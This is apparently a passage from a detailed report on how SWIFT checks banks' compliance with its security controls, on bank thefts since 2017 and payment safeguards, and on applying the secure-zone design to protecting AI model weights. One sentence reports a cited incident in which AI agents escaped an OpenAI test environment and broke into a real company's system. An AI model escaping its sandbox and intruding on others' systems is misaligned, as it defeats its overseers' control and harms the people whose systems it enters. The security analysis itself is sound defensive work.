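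Staffing remains a problem. The committee found that each SWIFT transaction at the bank needs five competent officers in different roles, and officials told the committee they were short of technical staff. In June 2026 the Dhaka newspaper Manab Zamin, summarising a story in the daily Ajker Patrika, reported that the official inquiry had found several remaining weaknesses in the bank's international payment system.

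## How compliance is attested and checked

Each year, every bank sends SWIFT an attestation, which is a statement about its controls. Someone who does not run the controls must check it first. Other banks can then ask to see it, and supervisors can look it up. SWIFT can report a bank that falls short but does not disconnect it for that.

### The yearly cycle

A set of controls takes about two years to get from the first consultation to the final deadline. For v2023, SWIFT planned to send out feedback forms in December 2021, discuss the changes in a working group and publish the result in July 2022, according to slides that Dazard, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) presented for SWIFT. Publication required approval from SWIFT's board and no objection from the central banks that oversee SWIFT. Users then had until 31 December 2023 to attest.

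SWIFT users attest their compliance between July and December in a web application called KYC ("know your customer") Security Attestation. SWIFT's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation* explains that a new user has to attest before it goes live on the network. According to the National Bank of Belgium (2023), which leads the oversight of SWIFT, users since v2023 have indicated compliance by ticking a single box, and they can add comments. They must also name the company or internal department that did the assessment.

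A bank that misses a mandatory control must still submit an attestation and declare the failure. "Attested" therefore means only that a bank has submitted its statement, while "compliant" means that the bank says it meets every mandatory control that applies to it. Most of the figures SWIFT publishes are about attestation.

### From self-attestation to independent assessment

At first SWIFT relied on users' own reports of their compliance. The policy announced in *Enhancing security; increasing transparency* (2017) required every user to submit a self-attestation by the end of that December. Users only had to state how far they complied at that point, but they had to confirm full compliance by the end of 2018. SWIFT (2018) warned that it might report those that did not to their supervisors.

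In January 2018, users reported an average compliance rate of 77% across the controls, and 52% for the control with the lowest rate, according to slides by Dazard and colleagues. The average rose to 94% a year later and 97% by January 2021. Most of the increase came in 2018, when compliance became compulsory. Many banks probably improved their systems that year, since they had known the rules since the previous April. But the requirement also gave them a reason to judge their own controls generously, and SWIFT did not yet require an independent check from every user.

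SWIFT has required users to support their attestations with an independent assessment since 2021. Users can still submit a self-assessment, but SWIFT treats it as non-compliant, according to its page *Independent assessment*. In the first year, over 94% of the users that attested had an independent assessment, according to SWIFT's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022).

The share of compliant users seems not to have dropped once assessors started checking, as it should have if banks had been exaggerating before 2021. The National Bank of Belgium found compliance levels at the end of 2022 in line with those of 2020 and 2021. This is mild evidence that most self-attestations had been roughly honest. But the assessors may have been lenient, or banks may have fixed the faults assessors found and then submitted their attestations.

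### Who may assess a bank

A bank may use its own staff, an outside company or a mixed team for the assessment. According to SWIFT's *Perform an Independent Assessment*, SWIFT accepts all three equally, provided nobody assesses their own work or controls they helped to design. Banks often speak of three lines of defence: the people who run the controls, the risk and compliance staff who oversee them, and internal audit. An internal assessor has to come from the second or third line, or from a separate team set up for the job. At the end of 2023, about half of the independently assessed users had chosen an internal assessor, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024).

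Assessors need experience with a recognised security standard, such as the one for card payments, and the lead assessor also needs a professional certificate. SWIFT launched its own certification scheme in mid-2023, after users complained that assessments were growing in scope and cost. The National Bank of Belgium attributed these problems mainly to inconsistent quality among assessors and a lack of standard reports. SWIFT monitors the work of certified assessors, but banks are free to use others. The attestation application now flags assessments by certified assessors so that other banks can identify them.

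None of these assessors is entirely free of pressure. An internal auditor works for the bank that wants a good result, and an outside company wants the bank to hire it again next year. SWIFT's rule matters for a company like BDO, which sells both assessments and help putting the controls in place. A consultant who designed a client's firewall rules should not also assess them. In 2021 SWIFT also let service providers assess their own customers under certain conditions. This seems a weaker form of independence, since a provider has a stake in its customers passing.

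### What the assessor does

KPMG's *What is SWIFT CSP?* says the assessment takes three to five days, mostly for remote interviews, and includes a visit to check physical security. The report takes another two weeks. Assessors at IT Governance, a British security company, read the bank's documents, interview payment staff and administrators, and draw up a test plan that concentrates on the greatest risks, according to its *SWIFT CSCF annual assessment*.

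SWIFT asks for an assessment rather than an audit because an assessment costs less and takes less time. According to BDO, an auditor follows set standards and checks whether a control worked throughout a past period, while an assessor does a higher-level review with looser testing requirements.

A bank must, for example, promptly close the zone account of anyone who leaves. An assessor might read the bank's procedure and compare the current list of accounts with the current list of staff. An auditor would also check when the bank closed the account of each person who left during the year. Only the auditor would discover an account that the bank left open for five months and closed the week before the visit.

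### Evidence that the logins are separate

For the zone's credentials, the assessor has to find out where each system really checks a login. A diagram with two directories on it shows what the bank intended, perhaps several years ago. The settings on the machines are better evidence:

| Question | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which directory checks logins in the zone? | A network diagram | Login settings on the jump server, the SWIFT machines and the messaging interface |
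| Do office accounts work in the zone? | A written policy | A failed attempt to log in to the jump server with a working office account |
| Does a trust relationship admit office accounts? | An administrator's assurance | The zone directory's list of trusts, with the direction of each |
| Can someone open the zone with an office account? | A list of firewall administrators | Login settings on the firewall and on the virtualisation platform or cloud account |
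| Does anything outside the zone hold its passwords or hashes? | A statement that backups are encrypted | The location of the decryption key, and the accounts that scanners and backup tools use |

Trying an office login on the secure zone takes a minute, but a failure shows only that one office account does not work at one entry point. The messaging interface could still check logins against a server in the office network, as RSA's instructions for Alliance Access would allow, and the firewall could still accept its administrators' office passwords.

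The five pieces of better evidence together would not show that a clerk uses the same password in both directories, so the assessor can also ask whether the bank has compared the two sets of password hashes.

### When an older assessment will do

A bank does not need a full assessment every year. Its assessor may rely on last year's, and BDO lists four conditions that each control has to meet:

- the assessor tested it against last year's version of the framework or a newer one
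- last year's result did not itself rely on the year before, or on an outside audit report
- the new version does not materially affect how the bank has implemented the control
- neither the control nor the bank's SWIFT systems have materially changed.

The assessor also has to agree to the reuse, and SWIFT allows it only once. A bank that relies in 2026 on its 2025 assessment needs a full assessment in 2027. SWIFT used to let banks reuse a report for up to two years from its date.

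New mandatory controls, such as v2026's control 2.4 on back-office traffic, limit this shortcut. A bank whose 2025 assessor skipped control 2.4 needs at least a new check on it, but one whose assessor covered it while it was still advisory may be able to reuse the result.

The assessor can also use reports that the bank or its suppliers commissioned for other purposes, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines a company's security controls. The report must cover the relevant SWIFT controls and, according to BDO, the period it covers must have ended no more than 18 months before the attestation. In BDO's example, a bank that attests on 24 December 2026 can rely on a report for a period ending on 30 June 2025.

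The bank in that example does not have to attest again until the end of 2027, so the attestation would, in its last months, rest on tests at least two and a half years old. Evidence that old may be fine for the lock on a server room, but it is less reassuring for a list of firewall rules, which an administrator can change in a few minutes.

### One bank's year

The small bank with eight operators starts preparing for 2026 when SWIFT publishes v2026 in July 2025. Its two administrators review the changes and find that the new link they were planning between the accounting system and the messaging interface needs strong encryption from the start, so they add encryption to the plan.

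In March 2026 the bank's firewall fails, and a network technician installs a new one over a weekend. To save time, he connects its administrator login to the corporate directory so he can use his usual office account. He means to change this later and forgets.

In September, the outside assessor checks the bank's claim that the zone's logins are separate from the office's. The zone's directory holds only the accounts it should and has no trust relationships, and the jump server refuses an office account. These results support the claim. But when the assessor asks to see the firewall's rules, the technician logs in with his office password, so that login is not separate.

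An intruder who controlled the corporate directory could have done the same, so the assessor marks control 1.1 as not met. This is the only gap, but a single unmet control makes the bank non-compliant.

The repair takes two days. The bank connects the firewall to the zone directory, removes the link to the corporate one and gives the firewall's administrators new accounts with a second factor. It also compares the firewall's rules with the approved list and reads six months of its login records in case somebody had used the opening. It finds nothing unusual. The assessor comes back in October, watches the firewall reject an office account and changes the result.

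In November the bank truthfully attests that it meets every mandatory control and names the assessor's company. A foreign bank that reads the attestation would probably not learn that the zone's firewall had depended on the corporate directory from March to September, because the attestation describes the bank's compliance at the time it submits. If the technician had replaced the firewall in November, just after the assessor's last visit, the bank would have attested in good faith and the gap might have stayed open for most of 2027.

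If the repair had continued past 31 December, the bank would have had to attest as non-compliant, but it could still have sent payments on 1 January.

### Who sees the result

A bank's counterparties, the institutions it exchanges messages with, can see its compliance status in the application. They have to ask for the details of its attestation, and the bank decides whether to share them. Dazard and colleagues describe tools that make this less tedious, such as bulk requests for up to 250 counterparties and a list of institutions whose requests the bank approves automatically. Requests rose by more than 45% in 2021.

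National bank supervisors can see for themselves, in real time, which SWIFT users fall short. They have used this access less than SWIFT's overseers hoped, according to the National Bank of Belgium. One obstacle is that some countries have several supervisors, and SWIFT first has to work out which of them is responsible for which bank.

SWIFT reserves the right to report a user for any of five reasons:

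- it has no valid attestation
- it does not comply with the mandatory controls
- it had no independent assessment
- it connects through a service provider that does not comply
- it did not complete an external assessment that SWIFT had ordered.

Some users, such as industrial companies that send their own payment orders, have no financial supervisor. SWIFT may report these users to their messaging counterparties instead.

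### What SWIFT can do to a bank that falls short

BDO tells its clients that SWIFT will not remove a bank from the network for submitting a non-compliant attestation. Submitting no attestation, however, is a breach of contract. The pressure on a non-compliant bank comes mostly from counterparties, which may ask awkward questions or delay new business, and from supervisors, which can use whatever powers national law gives them.

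This restraint is understandable, because a bank cut off from SWIFT could struggle to pay for its customers' imports, and some small countries have only a few connected banks. A threat of disconnection would also give banks a strong reason to hide their faults. The present system already rewards false attestation to some extent, since a bank can avoid appearing as non-compliant by concealing a gap.

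SWIFT's main response to this is that it can order an external assessment. Deloitte says SWIFT selects some users at random each year and is also more likely to choose users it considers at high risk of an incident, for example because they were non-compliant. The assessor must be external and must cover at least every mandatory control for the user's architecture type by 31 December of the same year.

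How much this deters a dishonest bank depends on its chance of being selected. If SWIFT picked one user in fifty at random each year (an invented figure), a bank that attested falsely would have about a 10% chance of being picked over five years. A careful bank might still worry, because if caught it would have to explain the false statement to its supervisor as well as fix the fault.

The overseers of SWIFT itself relied on persuasion until 2025, when Belgium, where SWIFT has its headquarters, passed a law that makes their requirements enforceable. The law was due to take effect in early 2026, according to *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (Goret and de Guzman, 2025). It binds SWIFT, not the banks that use the network, so it gives SWIFT no new power over a user that ignores the controls.

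### How many users attest, and how many comply

The year-end figures below come from SWIFT's announcements and the reports of the National Bank of Belgium, with those for 2024 taken from SWIFT's *Annual review 2024*.

| End of | Users with a valid attestation | Attesting users with an independent assessment | Users that reported meeting all mandatory controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89% | Not yet required | Not yet required |
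| 2021 | 89% | Over 94% | No figure |
| 2022 | 87% | 96% | 79% of attesting users |
| 2023 | 86% | 93% | 84%, but of which users is unclear |
| 2024 | 94% | 91% | No figure |

SWIFT does not seem to have published figures for 2025.

If 94% of users had a valid attestation in 2024 and 91% of those users had an independent assessment, then about 86% of all users had both (0.94 × 0.91). This assumes that SWIFT counted the same set of users for both figures, which it does not state explicitly.

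The other 14% are less worrying than they look. About 6% had no valid attestation, and roughly 8% attested without an independent assessment. Since v2023, SWIFT has not required the assessment for users that only receive messages, but it blocks them from sending any. The National Bank of Belgium reported that SWIFT had identified more than 1,100 of these. The network has about 11,500 institutions, and 8% of that is slightly under 1,000, so the exemption could account for nearly all of the 8%. It would also explain why the share with an independent assessment has fallen since 2022. The comparison is approximate, because the 1,100 are network addresses and one institution can have several.

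The rise from 86% to 94% in a single year is harder to explain, though late submissions may account for part of it. In early 2018, SWIFT mentioned several hundred organisations that had attested after the deadline or were about to, so a count in February would be higher than one on 31 December.

Fewer users report full compliance than attest. At the end of 2022, 87% of users had attested, and 79% of those reported meeting every mandatory control, or about 69% of all users. For 2023, the National Bank of Belgium gives a compliance figure of 84% but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of the users that attested or of all users. The first reading would mean that about 72% of all users reported full compliance, and the second that nearly every user that attested did. The first seems more likely, since the bank describes the levels as in line with the two previous years. The review for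 2024 does not include a compliance figure, so the most recent public one is nearly three years old.

According to SWIFT, users with valid attestations sent over 99% of the traffic in 2024. This is reassuring about the network as a whole, but it is a poor guide to where a theft might happen. Bangladesh Bank's foreign payments on its busiest days in 2021 would have made up about 0.0004% of the 53 million messages the network carried on an average day in 2024. A few hundred small users without a valid attestation could be attractive targets and still barely affect the 99% figure.

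### Why most large institutions fail at first

Deloitte reports much worse results. In more than 200 assessments in 2025, it found that 80% of large financial institutions failed at first, and 10% still failed when reassessed after repairs.

Deloitte words this finding in two ways. At the top of the page, 80% of large institutions "failed their initial assessments", and further down, 80% "weren't compliant with any assessed controls". Deloitte probably means that they failed at least one control. Taken literally, the second wording would mean that they failed every control, which is hard to believe of large banks that had been through several of these assessments, and harder still if most of them had fixed everything by December.

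On that reading, the figure is less shocking, because a bank has many chances to fail. Suppose there are 25 mandatory controls and a bank has a 94% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 25 is 0.94^25, or about 21%, so 79% of such banks would fail at first, despite meeting about 23 controls on average. In practice failures are not independent, since a badly run bank tends to fail several controls at once, but a high pass rate on each control can still go with a high failure rate for banks.

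Deloitte also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells assessments and advice on passing them, and it urges readers of the page to get in touch. Its clients are not a random sample of SWIFT users, and some may have hired it because they expected problems. Deloitte does not break the 200 assessments down by size of institution, so the 80% figure may be based on a much smaller number of large institutions.

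Still, Deloitte's figures and SWIFT's can both be right, because they describe different points in the year. The small bank with the new firewall would count as a failure in Deloitte's September figures and as compliant in SWIFT's December ones. If most large institutions go through something similar, the independent assessment is useful because it finds faults that the banks had missed and gets them repaired. That would also mean that many banks are not compliant for part of the year. Deloitte attributes the new gaps to changes in the banks' own systems and in SWIFT's requirements. Only gaps caused by changes in a bank's own systems mean that its protection has got worse since the last assessment.

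In an ordinary assessment, the assessor checks whether the bank has a firewall, a separate login system and a second factor, and whether they are set up properly, but nobody tries to break in. An intruder looks for a route the assessor didn't ask about, such as a forgotten script with a password in it, and may combine several small weaknesses that would each have passed the assessment. Banks can hire testers to try to break in this way. Goret and de Guzman describe a scheme called TIBER, in which supervisors work with ethical hackers who imitate real attackers, and European Union rules now include tests of this kind. These tests cover fewer banks and take far longer than a week of interviews, so they could not replace the yearly assessment of more than 11,000 users.

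The same article describes a July 2024 survey of 132 financial firms preparing for the new European rules. The main gaps included weaknesses in dividing up networks and in managing accounts and access. The survey covered whole firms, not just their secure zones, so a bank could report such weaknesses and still have a compliant zone for its SWIFT systems.

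## Attacks since 2017 and what the secure zone leaves open

Thieves kept attacking banks' SWIFT systems after the Customer Security Programme began. A successful theft is evidence against the secure zone only if the robbed bank had one. Three of the four thefts below happened before the end of 2018, the deadline for banks to meet all the mandatory controls.

| Bank | Date | Amount sent | Reported loss | Public information about its secure zone |
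|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan | October 2017 | $60.1 million | Up to $160,000 | General criticism from the regulator |
| City Union Bank, India | February 2018 | About $1.9 million | $1 million, with a further €300,000 frozen in Turkey | No details known |
| Banco de Chile | May 2018 | Unclear | $10 million | No details known |
| Bank of Valletta, Malta | February 2019 | €13 million | Just under €1 million | No details known |

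### Four thefts from 2017 to 2019

The thieves at Far Eastern sent the money to accounts in the United States, Cambodia and Sri Lanka, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Far Eastern International Bank* (2017). The bank recovered nearly all of it, but Taiwan's financial regulator still fined the bank T$8 million (about $267,000), more than it had lost. The regulator found that the bank had managed accounts inappropriately and had not strengthened its SWIFT safety system, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's Far Eastern Int'l fined T$8 mln over SWIFT hacking incident*. Those findings suggest weak protection, but they don't establish whether the SWIFT machines were separate from the office network.

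According to Cyber Defense Magazine, one of the malicious programs had login details for the bank's network written into its code, so the intruders had already stolen some office credentials when they built it. Nobody has said publicly whether those credentials also worked on the SWIFT machines. BAE Systems' *Taiwan Heist Lazarus Tools and Ransomware* (2017) links the theft to Lazarus, the group the FBI connects with the Bangladesh Bank theft. BAE Systems suspects the intruders also released ransomware, which locks files, to distract the security staff.

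On the evening of 6 February 2018, thieves disabled the SWIFT printer at City Union Bank, a small private lender in southern India, and sent three fraudulent payments. Staff took the printer problem for a network failure, rebooted the system and went home at about 10 or 10:30 pm. They found the payments the next morning when they checked the previous day's transactions. The bank recovered $500,000 that was on its way to Dubai, and a Turkish bank froze €300,000. In China, someone used forged documents to collect the remaining $1 million, according to City Union Bank (2018).

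The bank's chief executive said the theft happened despite security measures the bank had added only days before (Varadhan, 2018). He did not say what the measures were, so they may have been unrelated to separating the SWIFT systems.

On 24 May 2018, Banco de Chile disconnected 9,000 branch computers because of a virus. Meanwhile, the thieves sent payments through SWIFT, mainly to Hong Kong. The bank eventually noticed and cancelled some of them, according to Iturrieta and Sherwood (2018). According to Paganini's *Crooks used a KilllDisk wiper in an attack against Banco de Chile*, the security company Trend Micro found that the malware erased the first part of each disk and shut the machine down, and concluded that this was only a distraction. Disconnecting the branches alone did not stop the payments. A bank with a secure zone can also cut the zone off from the office at the first sign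 of such an attack.

Chile's banking regulator told parliament the next month that the bank had set aside 8,672 million pesos, about $13.7 million. Most of this was for the incident, and 1,800 million pesos was for consultants and technology. The regulator's slides (Farren Risopatrón, 2018, *Presentación Situación Incidente Operacional Banco de Chile*) cover the disruption to branches and customers' complaints, but not how the bank protected its SWIFT systems.

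Of the four thefts, the one at Bank of Valletta is the hardest to reconcile with an effective programme, because it came six weeks after the deadline for full compliance. Investigators believed the attackers got in by posing as the French stock market regulator, according to FinTech Futures' *Cyberattack keeps Bank of Valletta off grid*. The Paypers reports that staff noticed discrepancies in the bank's international payments soon after opening on 13 February 2019. The bank then closed for more than a day. It had recovered €10 million by May, according to OCCRP's *UK Arrests Cyber-Thieves Who Stole Millions from Maltese Bank*. The lower final loss in the table comes from a Times of Malta headline that August, reproduced in the forum thread *Major Malta bank suspends operations after cyber attack alert* (2019).

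It is not publicly known whether Bank of Valletta met the mandatory controls. If it did, the thieves either bypassed a compliant secure zone or exploited something the controls did not cover. If it did not, the theft shows only that a bank that missed the compliance deadline was still vulnerable.

The record after 2019 is less clear. In November 2026 the French group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa disclosed that hackers had stolen about €100 million by using the group's own account to make fraudulent transactions with other financial institutions, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The theft resembles the earlier ones, but it should not be counted as a SWIFT case without knowing which network carried the transfers.

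### Would fewer thefts show that the zone works?

SWIFT's *Three years on from Bangladesh* (2019) provides the best evidence that the secure zone works. It describes the attacks SWIFT investigated over the previous fifteen months. In most of them, the intruders had taken over office PCs but had not yet reached the payment systems, as one would expect if secure zones were keeping them out.

We would also expect this if banks were simply catching intruders earlier. SWIFT credits closer work with antivirus companies and incident response teams for identifying the targeted banks. Attackers often spent weeks or months studying a bank before they tried to steal anything, so many of those caught on office PCs may never have tried to get into the secure zone.

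Some thieves reach the payment system and send money but fail to keep it. At Far Eastern they sent $60.1 million, and the bank lost at most 0.3% of it because it recovered the rest afterwards. The small loss is therefore not evidence that the bank's defences worked, since the intruders got all the way through them.

Banks now have better tools for stopping and recovering payments. SWIFT's Payment Controls Service checks each payment before it leaves, using rules the bank has chosen, and can require confirmation through another channel. Another SWIFT service lets banks stop and recall payments already sent. SWIFT found that thieves had begun withdrawing the money within hours, so speed matters more than it did in 2016.

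Banks may also keep thefts quiet. SWIFT does not name the victims, and Russia's central bank waited until 2018 to disclose a $6 million theft through SWIFT the year before, doing so "quietly", according to FinTech Futures' *Hackers swipe $2m from India's City Union Bank via Swift*. Secrecy can explain a fall in reported thefts only if it has increased, which is plausible because smaller thefts are easier to hide and forged orders have become smaller. Until early 2018, SWIFT typically saw forged orders for $10 million or more each. The average then fell to between $250,000 and $2 million, with about ten orders per attack. A typical attempt would therefore total between $2.5 million and $20 million, far less than the nearly $1 billion that thieves tried to take from Bangladesh Bank.

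The thieves also found other targets. In charges unsealed in 2021, the US government accused three North Korean programmers of trying to steal more than $1.2 billion from banks through forged SWIFT messages between 2015 and 2019. The Malta Independent's *Three North Korean hackers charged in US with €13m BOV heist* (2021) identifies Bank of Valletta as one of those banks. The charges also include thefts of $75 million from a Slovenian cryptocurrency company in December 2017 and $24.9 million from an Indonesian one in September 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks*.

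In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). That is about five times the total of $1.2 billion in attempted bank thefts in the 2021 charges, so a group that can rob an exchange has less reason to spend a year inside a small bank.

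Secure zones may not be why thieves moved to cryptocurrency companies. Those companies held more and more money, and nobody can recall a cryptocurrency transfer the way a bank can recall a payment, so the thieves might have moved even if banks had done nothing. Some thieves still target banks, as the Arkéa theft suggests, and some can take money without entering a payment system. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that a scam using AI messages cost Intesa Sanpaolo millions.

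These explanations can combine. Suppose thieves rob 20 banks through SWIFT in one year, and half of the thefts become public. A few years later, half of the thieves have switched to stealing cryptocurrency, and the rest break into only 10 banks' payment systems. Six of those banks stop or recover the payments, and half of the other four thefts become public. Newspapers would report two thefts instead of ten, even though the secure zone had not stopped any intruders.

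SWIFT is well placed to test the secure zone because it holds the banks' attestations and its investigators learn how far intruders got at each bank they examine. If compliant banks kept intruders out of their payment systems more often than similar noncompliant banks, that would be evidence that the controls work. SWIFT does not seem to have published such a comparison.

It would also need to allow for thieves who choose their victims. Ghaleb Alaumary, who pleaded guilty to laundering money for the North Korean group, discussed how closely payments were monitored at the Maltese bank and at the Romanian banks due to receive its money. MLex's *North Korean hackers said to have identified banks' vulnerabilities* describes the exchange and adds that smaller banks in high-risk countries were the most frequent victims. If one bank improves its defences, the thieves may therefore move to another,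 and the total number of thefts may not fall.

### Staff who misuse their own access

A secure zone lets authorised staff in, so it offers little protection against them. In February 2018 India's Punjab National Bank disclosed a fraud of about $1.8 billion. Dark Reading's *SWIFT Network Used in $2 Million Heist at Indian Bank* (2018) reports that insiders conspired in it. They allegedly used SWIFT to send other banks guarantees for loans to a jeweller's companies.

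These messages had no matching entries in the bank's ledgers, as Oneindia's *City Union Bank CEO blames 'cyber attack' for fraud* reports. The forged payments at City Union, which became public only days later, had no matching entries either. City Union insisted that there was no evidence that staff were involved in its own case.

The four-eyes rule helps against a single dishonest employee, but not against two who work together, so the bank has to look at the payments themselves. SWIFT therefore asks banks, in Control 2.9 of its framework, to keep outgoing payments within the bounds of their normal business.

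One way to do this is to limit amounts. Suppose the small bank with eight operators usually sends about $3 million a day, in payments of no more than $400,000. It could block any payment above $500,000 and any that would take the day's total above $4 million, unless a manager outside the payments team confirms it.

An insider then sends ten forged payments of $450,000 at the end of a normal day, each below the limit for a single payment. The first two bring the day's total to $3.9 million, and the daily limit of $4 million blocks the other eight, so the bank loses $900,000 instead of $4.5 million. The attackers that SWIFT studied had reduced the size of their payments, presumably to avoid detection, so a limit on single payments is no longer enough.

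The bank can also limit when staff send payments. Blocking payments at night would have obstructed the thieves in Dhaka and at City Union. This is less useful against an insider, who can act during the working day. SWIFT found that outside attackers had also begun to send forged payments during business hours, to blend in with real ones.

Checking where the money goes may work better. Most of the forged payments that SWIFT investigated passed through a combination of sending, receiving and final banks that the victim had not used in the previous two years. The small bank could hold every payment that uses a new combination until someone phones the customer. This would delay some real payments, but a small bank probably has few new combinations each week.

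The last check is reconciliation, in which the bank compares the payments in its own books with those that other banks report making from its accounts. In the vast majority of cases SWIFT investigated, thieves typed the orders directly into the messaging interface, so the payments appeared in the other banks' statements but not in the victim's books. A careful comparison would have exposed them.

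SWIFT sells a daily report, based on its own record of the bank's messages, that arrives through a separate channel. The report still lists a payment if an intruder disables the bank's printer or deletes messages from the bank's database. However, somebody has to compare the report with the bank's own records, and that person should not be able to send payments, because a conspirator could ignore any discrepancy.

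Reconciliation usually happens after the money has left. City Union found the forged payments the next morning and still lost $1 million. Limits can stop a payment before it is sent, but only if an intruder or dishonest administrator cannot change them. A bank should therefore enforce them on a system that the administrators of its payment machines do not control.

### Forged orders from the back office

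Thieves can defeat that comparison by forging the order earlier, in the bank's accounting system, whose instructions the firewall lets through. The false payment then appears in both the bank's books and the other bank's statement, so the two records match.

SWIFT's 2019 findings suggest that this was uncommon at the time. It may become more attractive as banks make the messaging interface harder to reach, because SWIFT lets them leave the accounting system outside the secure zone.

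Control 2.4 now covers the data passing between the SWIFT systems and the first back-office systems they connect to, and is meant to keep it confidential, unaltered and authentic. BDO explains that in practice this means strong encryption. The control became mandatory for new connections in v2026, and SWIFT expects to extend it to older ones in v2028. On the usual timetable, banks would have until 31 December 2028 to report on the older connections, almost thirteen years after the theft from Bangladesh Bank. SWIFT's caution is understandable, since many old accounting systems cannot encrypt their messages without expensive changes, but the old connections are probably also the least protected.

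Suppose a bank's accounting system sends instructions to a middleware server, which passes them on to the messaging interface. One of the two ways the bank can meet the control is to encrypt each part of the route separately. An intruder listening on the network then cannot read or change an instruction. But the middleware server has to decrypt each instruction before sending it on, so an intruder on that server could change the payee's account number.

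The bank can instead protect the instruction all the way from the accounting system to the SWIFT systems. If the instruction carries a digital signature, the messaging interface can check it on arrival and detect any change the middleware server made. This is safer but harder to add to old software.

Neither method helps if the intruder controls the accounting system. That system would encrypt and sign the false instruction, and the messaging interface would correctly confirm where it came from. The bank has to compare the payment with something the intruder cannot reach, such as the customer's original request. At the small bank, the approver can do this for every payment. A bank that sends thousands a day has to rely mostly on screening for unusual amounts and payees, and have staff check only the payments it flags.

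### Faster attackers and a yearly rulebook

*SWIFT Systems and the SWIFT Customer Security Program*, a threat analysis by the Finnish security company F-Secure, discusses the programme alongside attacks on banks in seven countries, including Ecuador, Vietnam and Nepal. It describes how the attacks grew more sophisticated over time. A 2017 report by SWIFT and BAE Systems also found that attackers had become better at getting around individual controls in banks' own systems, according to Finextra's *Swift warns of growing cyber-crook sophistication*.

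This is a problem for any fixed list of controls, because attackers can look for whatever the list leaves out. SWIFT has responded by revising the list every year. The later rules on customer connectors and back-office links extended protection to systems that an intruder could have used to get around the original zone. But SWIFT gives banks up to 18 months to make each change, and much longer for the old back-office connections.

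AI makes this delay more dangerous. BDO warns that AI can help attackers find software flaws and write programs to exploit them faster. As examples of what has changed, the firm cites Anthropic's Mythos model and an incident in which AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into a real company's system.

According to BDO, SWIFT is responding in 2026 by assessing the new risks, assuming that intruders may already be inside, fixing weaknesses faster and exploring how AI could help with defence. It has added no separate controls for AI and wants banks to apply the existing ones more urgently.

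There is a good case for this, because the secure zone already assumes that an intruder controls the office network, and AI cannot help an intruder find a password in the corporate directory if it isn't there. Banks would also have up to 18 months to put any new controls in place. But an assessor cannot measure urgency. Under the v2022 guidelines, a bank that reviews its firewall rules once a year has done what SWIFT suggested, however quickly an attacker could find a mistake in them. SWIFT could shorten such intervals without writing new controls.

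AI may also give banks less time to catch intruders before they reach the payment system. SWIFT has seen attackers stay quietly in customers' systems for more than 12 months before trying to steal, and most of the attacks in its 2019 report failed during this early stage. An intruder who uses AI to map the network and search for credentials might need days instead of months. The small bank's firewall accepted office passwords from March until an assessor noticed in September, and an attacker working at that speed would probably have found the opening first.

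## Applying the design to AI model weights

Security researchers have proposed isolating model weights from a developer's ordinary network, apparently without drawing on what banks had learned. Later work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research institute that interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should keep out:

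- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is easiest
- **SL3:** criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees
- **SL4:** most operations by the leading state hacking organisations
- **SL5:** the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. SL3 is the first level that resembles a secure zone. The weights sit in a few centrally managed places, on machines that aren't used for less sensitive work, and researchers reach them only through software that makes copying hard. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, all weights except those in production use are on a completely isolated network. RAND thought in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5.

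Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the highest level, SL5, into draft requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their design has one boundary inside another. The outer boundary encloses a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that use them. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only tested and signed code, and nobody may write or try out code there. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this does not commit either company to building the design.

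Developers publish less about what they have built. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and computers run only approved programs. The company had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, but called these limits preliminary. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it had expanded testing of its security controls before releasing its Astra model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

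Storage practices probably vary. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, but predicted that developers would confine weights to data centres.

None of these sources appears to compare weights with SWIFT's secure zone, so the mapping below is an inference from the two designs. The comparison is most useful for logins, which the proposals for weights cover only briefly. RAND lists single sign-on, in which one corporate login opens many systems, among the measures for SL1, and the higher levels inherit it. Single sign-on is reasonable for most systems, but RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, and two layers that accept the same corporate login are hardly independent. RAND's list of real attacks includes a 2022 breach at Okta, a company that runs login systems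 for other organizations.

The authentication rules in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to prove their identity to one another, but don't cover staff. The draft deals only with measures that take years to prepare, so its omission of staff logins doesn't justify leaving them in the corporate system. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether the accounts that can access its weights come from its corporate directory.

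### How the parts correspond

| Bank's secure zone | AI developer's counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT systems | Weight environment: the storage, the AI chips that load the weights and the system that holds the decryption keys | There may be thousands of machines |
| Zone directory | A login system that corporate single sign-on cannot command | It also has to identify programs and AI agents |
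| Jump server | A controlled workplace for researchers | The picture on the screen can carry stolen data |
| Back-office instructions | Training jobs and customers' requests | A training job contains code, which may be able to read the weights |
| Limits on payments | Limits on outgoing data | The developer cannot recall what has left |

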